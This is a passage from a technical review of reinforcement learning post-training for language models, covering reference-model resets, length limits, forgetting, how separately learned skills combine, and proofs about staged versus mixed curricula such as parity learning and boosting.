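According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the update. ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 method that its developers say gives models new abilities, loosens this penalty in stages by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

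The survey's formula for the update shows what this changes. Besides the push from the reward, each token gets a push of

β × (reference probability ÷ current probability − 1)

If training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, the penalty's push is −0.75β, which makes the token less likely again. After the reference model is reset to the current model, both give the token a probability of 40%, and the push is zero. From then on, the penalty protects the new habit. A reset right after a warm-up stage should therefore help a skill last until it earns reward, but it would protect a bad shortcut just as well.

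*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that resets became necessary because scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when one long run continued with the same settings. Elsewhere, progress stopped while the KL divergence suddenly rose. Resetting the reference model restored stability and allowed further progress. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's running statistics, as ProRL's resets do, so the improvement may not have come from the looser penalty alone. POET also clears these statistics whenever a network moves to a new course, and Deng and colleagues cleared them each time they deleted a written step.

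### Length limits and loss of variety

A trainer has to limit the length of answers, and an answer cut off by the limit usually counts as a failure, which can make a good method look bad. Suppose a careful method is right 60% of the time when it finishes, but finishes within the limit only 20% of the time. It succeeds in 12% of attempts, so a quick method that succeeds in 20% will displace it. If a higher limit let the careful method finish 90% of the time, it would succeed in 54% of attempts. The shortened copying routine in Avida caused a similar problem, because it saved time immediately but blocked a more valuable function.

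DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, raised the limit on response length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. Starting low makes the early rollouts use less compute and discourages rambling. This reverses the usual order of relaxation, because the pressure is strongest at the beginning, when a careful method is most likely to be slow and clumsy. This schedule suits a model that can already finish many of its problems within the first limit. In e3, also from 2025, Amrith Setlur and colleagues raised the difficulty of the problems together with the token budget, which reduces the risk of punishing a long method on problems that need one.

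The third pressure is that as training makes successful answers more likely, the model's samples become more alike. If a method drops from 3% of attempts to 0.1%, the share of groups of 16 attempts that include it drops from about 39% to less than 2%. Training can then rarely reinforce the method, even if it would now succeed.

A common countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more of the possible next tokens. The survey lists both this bonus and the KL penalty as ways to keep outputs varied. Removing the KL penalty therefore relaxes one pressure but can strengthen another, because the model is freer to settle on a single way of answering.

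An entropy bonus can reward a model for varying its wording without changing its method, so it does not measure novelty in Lehman and Stanley's sense. A text generator has even more room for pointless variety than a robot in a maze without outer walls. A closer equivalent of novelty search would have to compare solution methods, which requires first deciding what makes two methods different.

### Whether a skill outlasts its reward

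In Avida, programs often lost even the skills that were rewarded. Twenty of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. In the closely studied population, the program lost two simple functions in two successive steps, but its descendants eventually performed all nine. The simple functions were still rewarded, so programs that regained them had an advantage.

Weak rewards may not be enough to preserve a function. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) report that when each mutation changed fitness by about 7.5% or less, Avida programs evolved no new logic functions and lost the ones they had. At about 20%, half of the functions evolved. Copying errors constantly damage the programs, so a function lasts only if selection removes the damaged copies fast enough.

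A long period without reward destroys intermediate skills in Avida, but it can leave them nearly intact in a language model trained with GRPO, which favours staged training. If every attempt in a group fails and there is no KL penalty, GRPO produces no update, so an unrewarded skill stays roughly as it was, although some optimisers also shrink the parameters slightly at every step, which could erode it slowly. The lack of updates may be why the warm-up in Sun and colleagues' experiment still helped after some 450 steps with very few full successes.

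That experiment is not a clean test, though, because every full success used the warm-up skills, such as writing a valid factory, so they kept earning some reward. A stricter test would be to teach a skill, train the model for a long time on tasks that do not use it, and then measure the skill directly.

Training on other tasks is the greater danger to intermediate skills. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network one set of addition facts and then a second, and it rapidly lost the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same parameters for both tasks and nothing in the second stage preserves what it learned in the first. Zhu and colleagues suspected a milder form of forgetting when their staged schedules did worse than a random mixture.

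Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had learned a new task equally well by the two methods, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The further a model moved from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more it forgot. Removing the KL penalty or resetting it repeatedly therefore calls for caution, because the freedom that lets a model develop a new skill can also make it lose old ones.

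The standard way to protect earlier skills is rehearsal, which mixes some old tasks into each new stage. Florensa and colleagues did this when they returned their robot arm to earlier starting positions, and training on a random mixture of tasks does it automatically. Under GRPO, rehearsal also adjusts itself. While the model solves an old problem every time, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward and produce no update. If its success rate slips to 95%, about 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure, and training starts to repair the skill. The drawback is that rehearsal uses computing time on rollouts that usually produce no update.

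Rehearsal works only for skills that have a separate task. A trainer can train the model again on easy graph problems or short multiplications, but a habit such as checking one's work may be rewarded only through the answers it improves. Whether the habit survives then depends on how soon it raises the success rate, and on whether a KL penalty or a tight length limit removes it first.

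## Whether separately learned skills combine

Staged training often teaches the parts of a hard task one at a time. Even if the model retains every part, the training succeeds only if the model can also use the parts together, an ability researchers call composition. Experiments on composition have given conflicting results, partly because they differed in what the models practised and how the skills fitted together.

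### How well two skills should combine

Suppose a model gets each of two skills right 90% of the time, and a task needs both. If its errors are independent and nothing else can go wrong, it should complete 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of such tasks. A model that scores 80% therefore has little trouble combining its skills, so to improve it needs better individual skills. A model that scores 25% has trouble combining them, because it fails most of the tasks whose parts it can do. The shortfall from 81% measures this failure to combine skills. With more skills, the expected score is the product of all the success rates, so three skills at 90% give 73% and ten give 35%.

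This yardstick assumes that errors in the two skills are independent and that the task needs no other skill or knowledge, which isn't always true. If both skills rely on the same piece of knowledge, the model will tend to fail at both on the same problems, and the expected score rises from 81% towards 90%. If the task needs something besides the two skills, a low score may mean only that the model lacks it.

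### Mathematics and bouncing balls

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills. Each training problem required only one skill of the pair, and each test problem required both. After training, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills. If success on each skill were independent, 69% on both would give about 48% on the combined problems, but most of the combined scores rose by only a few points and some did not rise at all.

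Some weak results in OMEGA were not failures to combine skills. Accuracy on pattern matching, for example, rose only from 6% to 22%, so the yardstick would be at most 22% for any problem that requires pattern matching.

The test problems also required more than applying two skills in a row. For one pair, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots would get 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, and might conclude that the two have no common factor. To find the answer, the model has to factorise further than root-finding requires, or realise that repeated division with remainder, the usual method for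 whole numbers, also works for polynomials. Training did not improve the model's score on this combination.

OMEGA deliberately made its problems difficult by excluding those that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. The yardstick assumes that the two skills are enough, so it is too strict for the remaining problems.

The practised skills made some difference. In the two best cases, training on the right pair raised the combined score by 7.5 and 15 points. When the team replaced one of the skills with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and replacing both often removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

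Yiyou Sun, the first author of OMEGA, also led the later paper that reported the Manufactoria experiments. That paper found that skills combined much better in another kind of programming. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons and give an object's exact position at a chosen time. The problems came in six families, each with one complication: a rotating object, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several objects. The model trained on 1,000 easy problems from each family, none of which combined two complications, and was rewarded only for programs that passed every test.

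After training, the model solved 70–85% of new easy problems from the six families. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none. If it handled each complication independently with 70–85% success, it would solve 49–72% of the combined problems, so it seems to have lost little by combining the skills. The expected rate may be somewhat higher, because all six families need similar collision code, and a model that gets this code wrong will fail at both complications.

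Sun and colleagues think that programs combine more easily because their parts fit together structurally. A simulator can update the container's position and then apply gravity at every time step, without any new idea about how the two interact. This could reasonably explain the difference from OMEGA, but they did not test it, and the experiments differed in other ways. The bouncing-ball model was newer and practised six skills together on six times as many problems. Bouncing-ball programs are also a popular informal test of language models, so the model's original training data may have included some with several complications.

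The bouncing-ball model still scored close to zero on what Sun and colleagues call qualitatively new dynamics, such as starting conditions that make an object repeat exactly the same path. They attribute this to the need for a new kind of solution, but it is not obvious why one is needed, since an accurate simulator would handle a repeating path like any other. OMEGA tests the same ability more clearly, with problems on which the practised method fails or becomes impractically long. Most scores there also stayed near zero. On matrix-rank problems of this kind, the model started at 70% and lost 30 points after training on ordinary ones, so practice with one method can make a model worse at finding another.

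### Practising on pairs

The models in both experiments had to work out for themselves how to combine their skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can directly teach models to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes any letter that repeats the letter before it, and another removes vowels. Applied in that order, they turn *tiheass* into *tiheas* and then into *ths*.

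Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. The model saw a function's definition and wrote worked answers. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the questions and trained the model to give the same answers without them, so it had to memorise what each function's name meant. This method, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), is SFT on the model's own correct answers.

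They then trained copies of this model with the definitions still hidden, some on single functions and others on pairs, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not practised in the second, so a copy could not do well by memorising particular pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, alongside the yardstick for functions that the model gets right 90% of the time.

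| Functions in the problem | Yardstick | Reinforcement learning on single functions | RFT on pairs | Reinforcement learning on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | under 25 | 15 | 64 |
| 3 | 73 | near 0 | at most 2.6 | 27–30 |
| 4 | 66 | near 0 | not given | about 15 |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, so its score on pairs was at least 56 points below the yardstick. The model clearly failed to combine its skills, because the pairs only required applying two known functions in turn.

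Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. More than half of the answers from the model trained on single functions ignored the composition, for example by working out only one function. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common error was a mistake in applying an individual function.

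Recognising that a task has several parts may therefore be a skill of its own. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly found that models learning from examples in the prompt needed to recognise the composition and match each basic skill to the right step.

Some of the shortfall on longer problems remained after practice on pairs. The model would score 64% on pairs if it got each function right 80% of the time and never misread the composition. At that rate, it should solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function ones, but it solved about 30% and 15%. Longer strings may explain part of the gap. Some functions repeat a string or add its mirror image, so later functions in a chain can receive much longer inputs than the 3 to 10 letters the model started with in the first stage.

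Reinforcement learning also worked much better than RFT on the same pairs. RFT learns only from correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely and samples new attempts after every update. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered.

Learning to combine string functions also helped the model solve the number puzzle Countdown. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both strings and Countdown, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. It solved 35% of three-number Countdown problems after practising single functions and pairs, 20% after practising single functions alone, and 17% with no reinforcement learning. A model that had practised string pairs but had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Even the best model solved only about 6% of four-number problems.

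Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found so little composition because its training never rewarded composition. This may be part of the explanation, but the bouncing-ball training never rewarded it either, and that model combined its skills well.

### When the first composed task is too hard

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its tasks used arithmetic modulo 11, in which counting returns to 0 after 10, with the numbers replaced by symbols. In a composed problem, each part after the first uses the previous answer. For example, the first part might be to solve 5x = 5 and the second to solve y + x = 1, which gives x = 1 and y = 0.

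One study trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by SFT on ordinary problems with two to five steps of arithmetic. The training data for one copy also included worked examples of two-part composed problems. The study then trained both copies by reinforcement learning on composed problems with three to five parts. The copy trained on the two-part examples improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it could do the individual parts.

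Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues. But Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their starting model could often solve given enough attempts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three parts.

This difference could decide whether the model ever earns a reward. Suppose a model can do every part of a problem but passes an answer correctly to the next part only 10% of the time. It would solve 10% of two-part problems, 1% of three-part problems and 0.01% of five-part problems. In groups of eight rollouts, the size Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, at least one rollout would succeed in 57% of groups on two-part problems, about one group in 13 on three-part problems and about one in 1,250 on five-part problems.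 The model without composed examples may simply have faced a zero-reward barrier, as plain reinforcement learning did on Amani and colleagues' pairs of joined word problems.

If this is right, the model should learn composition without any worked examples when reinforcement learning starts with two-part problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test this. Their model was also much smaller than Yuan and colleagues' and was trained on a different task, so the first step may not be the only reason the results conflict.

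### Practising whole tasks instead of parts

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that practice on composed tasks helped with single skills much more than practice on single skills helped with composed tasks.

He and colleagues used operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single-operation problem might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on single operations and another only on composed problems, for the same number of steps. They trained both copies on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested them on lengths of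 up to 30.

Practice on single operations helped only slightly with composed problems that repeated one operation, and little or not at all with those that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on the composed problems clearly improved performance on them, and the model did about as well on single operations as a model that had practised only those. He et al. found the same pattern with mixed operations in two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

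Some decline on long problems is expected, because even a model that gets 95% of operations right would complete only 21% of 30-operation problems if its errors were independent. Long problems therefore reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a test of single operations.

The contrast was greatest when a problem branched. To build a segment tree, a model computes a summary, such as the total, of each section of a list, then merges these into summaries of larger sections. It has to retrieve results from earlier branches as well as use the latest one. All the models were close to perfect on the single operations. Practising those operations did little to improve accuracy on the whole task, which soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model that had practised the whole task did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply on larger trees.

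Extra practice cannot easily explain this last result. Composed problems give more practice at each operation for the same number of training steps, because each problem contains many operations, but the segment-tree models had almost nothing left to learn about the single operations.

A more likely reason is that a model cannot earn a reward on the composed task without doing its parts correctly, whereas it can master single operations without ever continuing from its own earlier result. He and colleagues also offer a formal argument for this asymmetry. But composed practice brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills the training had not included, such as handling data with several dimensions.

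He et al. also ran a small test of this idea on tool use, where some requests needed one call to a software function and others needed several. Training on single-call requests again transferred poorly to multi-call requests, while training on multi-call requests worked for both. This is weaker evidence about composition than the data-structure results, because a model trained only on single calls may learn to stop after the first one. It might then fail even if it could choose and write every call correctly.

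They also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on worked solutions generated by a program. SFT did well on problems like those in training but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that this is a general advantage of reinforcement learning, because SFT often limits a model to the reasoning it has seen, while reinforcement learning helps it combine familiar steps in new ways.

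### Longer chains and different shapes

A trainer can often make composed tasks easily by joining problems with known answers. Xu and colleagues do this in *Composition-RL* (2026), where the model needs the answer to one problem to solve the next. They trained models of four sizes on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. The comparison models trained by reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems.

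| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on separate problems (%) | Trained with two-part problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gains. The model may learn to recombine its skills, or the joined problems may provide a better reward signal. The second problem uses the answer to the first, so a correct final answer is evidence that the first answer was also correct.

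It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the models got better at composition or more reliable on each part. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 74% accuracy on each of three independent parts would give an overall score of about 40%, and 89% would give about 70%. An improvement of 15 points per part could therefore account for the whole gain. Measuring composition itself would require each model's accuracy on the same parts separately.

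Sumeet Motwani and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2025. They chained primary-school word problems together, rewarding only the final answer, and lengthened the chains as the model improved. They report that the training also helped on harder mathematics problems that were not chains of shorter ones. The difficulty in this task curriculum comes from the number of parts, so the trainer does not have to find new problems of intermediate difficulty.

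Difficulty depends on more than the number of parts, though. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the order in which a model learned different kinds of Countdown solution. They drew each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations feeding into larger ones. For example, (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) is balanced because it combines two calculations of equal size, while *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)) is unbalanced because most of the calculation is on the right. Both use four numbers and three operations.

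The model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. Among trees of the same depth, it remained least reliable on those with most of the work on the right. This may be because a language model writes from left to right, so in the second example it has to write *a* and the minus sign before the calculation they depend on. The model also solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on, and some whose solutions had shapes it had not seen, so it had evidently learned to reuse smaller calculations. But a curriculum based only on how many numbers each problem contained would have missed much of what made the problems hard.

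### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-tested explanation for the conflicting results is that some models practised composed tasks and others did not. Yuan and colleagues trained copies of one model on either single functions or pairs, and He and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with three models and several data structures. In both studies, practice on composed tasks worked much better. The comparisons changed little besides the training tasks, though these were mostly artificial, and the bouncing-ball result shows that practice on composed tasks is not always necessary.

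Krishnamurthy and colleagues added or removed two-part examples before reinforcement learning to test the effect of what the model had already seen. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Some of its problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They taught one model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third a random mixture of both, then trained all three by reinforcement learning on longer problems of both types.

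Reinforcement learning raised the forward-only model's accuracy only slightly, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The backward-only model rose from 24.5% to 50.8%, with nearly all of the gain on problems that suited its method. The model with both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned which method to use for each type of problem. The other two models did not learn the method they lacked.

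These experiments controlled which examples the models saw in SFT, but not what they had seen in their original training. Earlier exposure could explain why bouncing-ball skills combined so well, and perhaps why Llama could already solve some pairs of nested functions. Checking this would require searching the original training data or training a model from scratch on data without such examples.

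Researchers have only partly tested the effect of how the parts fit together. He and colleagues found that problems with branches were harder than simple chains, even after practice on the whole task, but they used different data structures for the two. The comparison between OMEGA's mathematics and the bouncing-ball programs is even less informative, because the models, the skills and the amount of training all differed. A better test would use one pair of skills to build two sets of problems, one that a model can solve by using the skills in turn and one that also needs a new method. If a model trained only on the separate skills did well on the first set and badly on the second, the missing method would probably be the cause.

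The clearest practical lesson for trainers is to include composed tasks early in training, starting with those that have the fewest parts. Two-part problems reward the model for passing a result from one skill to the next, and the model is more likely to solve a two-part problem by chance than a five-part one. Practicing the single skills may still be worthwhile, since even a model that composes them perfectly will usually fail the whole task if it gets one part wrong.

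## What has been proved about staged and direct learning

When direct training fails in an experiment, a longer run or better settings might still have worked. For a simple enough task, a mathematical proof can sometimes rule this out. A separation result proves that one training procedure can learn a task in a feasible number of steps and that another cannot, whatever its settings. "Feasible" usually means that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *d*³ for *d* inputs. The sample bound for E2H is not a separation result, because it relies on an assumption about how much the earlier stages help.

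Every impossibility proof covers a particular kind of learner. Many concern learners that receive only averages over many examples, with a small error in each average. Researchers call this the statistical query model, and it resembles gradient descent, in which each update averages the gradients from a batch.

### Finding the bits in a parity

The standard example is parity, which is easiest to analyse with bits written as +1 and −1, so that the parity of *k* bits is their product. A learner sees strings of *d* bits, each labelled with the parity of the same *k* hidden positions, and must learn to predict the label. This is difficult because the labels give no hint of which positions matter. There is no zero-reward barrier, since every example comes with its label.

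If each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, neither a single bit nor the product of any wrong set of bits correlates with the label, so finding only some of the right bits does not help, as in AdaBack's parity task. With 100 bits there are about 75 million possible sets of five. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that the computation needed by gradient methods of limited precision grows as *d* to a power that increases with *k*. The task is hard only for some learners, since Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions quickly from about *d* examples.

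Now suppose each bit has a mean of μ, so it is +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. Multiplying the parity by a relevant bit includes that bit twice, and its square is 1. This leaves the product of the other *k* − 1 bits, which has a mean of μ^(*k*−1). Subtracting the product of the two separate means, μ × μ^*k*, gives

covariance of a relevant bit with the parity = μ^(*k*−1) − μ^(*k*+1) = μ^(*k*−1)(1 − μ²)

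An irrelevant bit is independent of the parity, so their covariance is 0. For *k* = 5 and μ = 0.8, a relevant bit's covariance with the parity is 0.41 × 0.36, or about 0.15. Estimates from 1,000 examples typically vary by about 0.02 through chance, so the five relevant bits stand out.

The best bias depends on *k*. The covariance is largest when μ² = (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which gives a μ of about 0.82 for five bits and 0.95 for twenty.

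A network can learn from biased examples which bits matter, but it may not learn the whole function. A string of 100 bits with μ = 0.8 contains about ten −1s, while an unbiased one contains about fifty. A network can fit the biased strings well and still fail on unbiased ones, so training has to move on to unbiased examples.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) prove that this two-stage method works. They train the first layer of a two-layer network on one large batch of biased examples, which identifies the relevant bits, and then train the second layer on unbiased examples. In the version of their method that needs less computation, the amount grows roughly as *d*³*k*⁸, so *k* is no longer in the exponent. The proof requires an even *k*, an unusual loss function, and specially chosen starting weights and learning rates. With a standard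 loss, the proven upper bound on computation rises to about *d*¹⁹.

They also tested more ordinary training on a parity of 20 bits out of 100. A network with 100 hidden units learned it in 16,000 epochs when the first stage used μ = 0.95. Its error on unbiased strings stayed at chance level throughout that stage and dropped quickly once the second stage began. Without the biased stage, the error was still at chance level after 25,000 epochs.

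### Whether the order itself helps

Cornacchia and Mossel's comparison changes the data as well as the order, because only the staged learner sees biased examples. It also requires someone to supply labelled examples with any chosen bias. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) give both learners the same mixture of examples, in which a fraction ρ of the strings are biased and the rest are unbiased. The staged learner picks out the biased strings by counting their −1s, trains on those first and then trains on everything. The other learner draws strings at random throughout.

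If ρ is below about 1/*d*⁴, the staged learner needs roughly *d* steps and the other learner needs at least roughly *d*². Both have the same examples available, so the gap comes from the order in which they use them.

A simpler calculation shows why mixing can hurt. If only 1% of the strings are biased, with μ = 0.8, the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant bit's covariance with a five-bit parity falls from 0.15 to 0.0015. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a learner that relies on these covariances needs more than 10,000 times as many examples to find the relevant bits as it would if all the strings were biased. If it separates out the biased strings first, it needs only 100 times as many.

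Abbe and colleagues' lower bound applies to parities of at least six bits and to gradient descent with added noise. The networks can be fully connected and of any depth, but they can have only about *d* parameters, and their initial weights must be symmetric across input positions. Nobody knows how to prove a matching bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The conditions are also extreme. For 100 bits, a ρ of 1/*d*⁴ is one string in 100 million, and the proof requires batches of about 1/ρ² examples, or 10¹⁶ ignoring constants.

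Their experiments suggest that order can matter under much milder conditions, but not always. For a five-bit parity with μ = 0.98, staging saved the most examples when 1% of the strings were biased. When half were biased, staging slowed learning. This agrees with the inference from the language-model experiments that order matters less when a random mixture already contains many useful easy examples.

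Easy examples can also be misleading, as the two-branch star graphs were. Cornacchia and Mossel construct functions that equal one parity when few of the bits are +1 and a parity of entirely different bits otherwise. Training first on strings of mostly −1s teaches only the first parity, which does not help with the balanced strings that come later. They prove that, for any schedule with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some function of this type. They conjecture that changing the proportion of +1s continuously would solve the problem.

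### Composing functions from a mixture

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task that, unlike parity, has a natural sequence of smaller parts that a network must compute in turn. Suppose a model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is then asked when John plays. It must combine these facts with one missing from the prompt, that a quarterback plays football.

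The formal task starts with one of *N* items and applies 2*k* permutations in turn. A permutation sends each item to a place in the list, with no two items sharing a place. Half of the permutations appear in the input, and the other half are hidden rules that the model has to learn. A statistical query learner that sees only full-length examples needs a number of queries or examples that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *k*. But about *kN* log *N* examples contain enough information to identify the hidden rules, so the obstacle is again the learning method.

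When the training data includes easier examples, a transformer can learn the task from roughly *k*⁴*N*⁶ examples. The curriculum starts with one pair of permutations and doubles the number of pairs at each stage until it reaches *k*, so a 16-fold composition needs only five stages. Each layer of the transformer joins two results from the layer below, which doubles the length it can handle.

Training on an unordered mixture of the same lengths has essentially the same guarantee. An untrained layer gives equal weight to every position, so its output contains no information that the next layer can learn from. The higher layers therefore get almost no gradient until the lower ones have learned their part, so training follows the order of the curriculum even though every length is present from the start.

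Training on a mixture succeeds here but fails in Abbe and colleagues' theorem, partly because the two mixtures contain different proportions of easy examples. Wang and colleagues weight every length equally, whereas Abbe and colleagues make the biased strings extremely rare. Neither theorem shows that one kind of schedule is always better.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee depends on a purpose-built transformer. It has no feed-forward layers, its value matrices are fixed in advance to fit a known solution, and each layer learns in one very large step. In a more realistic test, they trained a standard small transformer to compute 4-fold compositions from 100,000 examples. The model learned the task from an equal mixture of 1-, 2- and 4-fold examples but failed when all the examples were 4-fold.

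### Learning at the edge of competence

Those proofs concern supervised learning, while the theory in Huang and colleagues' work on multiplication and mixed difficulties covers reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer. Researchers say a problem is at the edge of a model's competence when the model can solve it sometimes but not reliably.

Huang and colleagues analyze a model that receives a starting state and a list of operations, and must work out the final state. The model can already apply any one operation almost perfectly, so training only has to teach its attention layer which operation to use at each step. They prove that reinforcement learning works on problems up to a certain length, but that beyond about twice that length the initial gradient becomes exponentially small in the problem's length.

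On these long problems, a model that guesses among 1,000 possible states still earns the reward about once in 1,000 attempts. But a lucky answer gives almost no information about which operations the model should have used, so reinforcing it does not help. A small success rate is therefore useful only if the successful attempts tend to use the right method. Supervised training on the steps avoids this problem because it gives the model the correct state before each step. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained this way learns to solve problems beyond the length at which reinforcement learning stalls.

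The paper's main theorem covers training on a mixture of lengths, each *R* times the one before. If *R* stays moderate, such as 2, practice on one length makes successes on the next length informative before progress stops. If *R* grows with the size of the problem, training has much longer periods of almost no visible improvement. Even then, once the success rate at the next length passes 1%, it rises to 99% comparatively quickly.

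This result does not require an explicit ordering. But the proof does not compare the mixture with an ordered schedule, so it does not show that mixing is as fast as the best order. It also assumes a one-layer transformer, in which the part that applies the operations is frozen, and training that follows the exact average gradient instead of estimates from a limited number of rollouts.

The last assumption matters for GRPO. In the theory, training on short problems keeps improving the attention layer after the model has nearly mastered them, which eventually makes longer problems learnable. GRPO gets no update from groups in which every rollout succeeds, so real training could lose some of this benefit, especially with small groups.

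### Choosing the problems that the model fails

Two papers from 2026 prove advantages for curricula that change with the model's performance. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tests itself on a collection of problems and concentrates on the ones it gets wrong.

In the supervised version, a verifier can easily check the learner's answers, while a teacher supplies worked solutions, which are harder to obtain. The algorithm trains a series of models, each mainly on the teacher's solutions to problems that the earlier models, voting together, still get wrong. Each round removes a constant share of the remaining errors, so only a few rounds are necessary. This is a form of boosting, an older method for combining weak models into an accurate one.

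Let *D* measure how rich the set of possible models is, and let ε be the permitted error rate. Ordinary supervised training needs about *D*/ε worked solutions, while the adaptive method needs about *D* log(1/ε). Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the first number by 100 but the second by only 3. The adaptive method still needs about *D*/ε problems, but the verifier can check most of them without a worked solution.

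For reinforcement learning, the number of rollouts needed also depends on a coverage number, *C*, which is roughly one divided by the chance that the starting model writes a correct chain of reasoning. The guaranteed number falls from about *DC*/ε rollouts to about *DC* + *D*/ε. Both figures are upper bounds, so the improvement is not strictly a separation result.

In the ten-step task, where each step succeeds 30% of the time, *C* is about 170,000. With a permitted error of 1%, the adaptive method lowers the proven upper limit on the work needed by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms. But it still needs enough attempts to get the first rare successes. If the model can never solve the problem, *C* is infinite, and choosing among the same hard problems cannot help.

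These guarantees assume that the set of possible models includes a perfect one, but they do not require the problems to come in any particular order or range of difficulty. The benefit comes from not using worked solutions on problems the model can already solve, as a fixed random mixture would.

### Splitting long problems into short ones

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, let the learner make shorter problems from the long ones. They model reasoning as a semiautomaton, a machine that starts in some state and uses the same rule to update it after reading each input symbol. For example, when keeping a running total modulo 11, the state is the total so far, each symbol is the next number to add, and the task is to predict the total after *T* steps.

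The current state contains everything the machine needs to continue. A 1,000-step problem can therefore be split into ten 100-step problems, each starting from the final state of the one before. A model that solves the short problems can solve the long one by running ten times in a row.

Errors accumulate across the ten blocks, but the chance of a wrong final state stays below 25% if each block goes wrong at most 2.5% of the time. The algorithm uses boosting to reach this accuracy, concentrating on blocks that the current models get wrong. It then splits the blocks into smaller ones and repeats the process until each block is a single step.

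In the supervised setting, the learner may ask for the state after any step, and each answer counts as one query. Splitting the problem once reduces the number of queries from about *DT* to about *D*√*T*. Splitting it repeatedly makes the number grow more slowly than any fixed power of *T*. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that methods that ask for every intermediate state, or only for final states, need queries at least in proportion to *T*.

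This way of counting queries favours the curriculum, because a query for the 500th state counts the same as a query for the first. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may look contrived, but point out that for tasks such as modular addition, a parallel computation can find one distant state without producing every earlier state in sequence.

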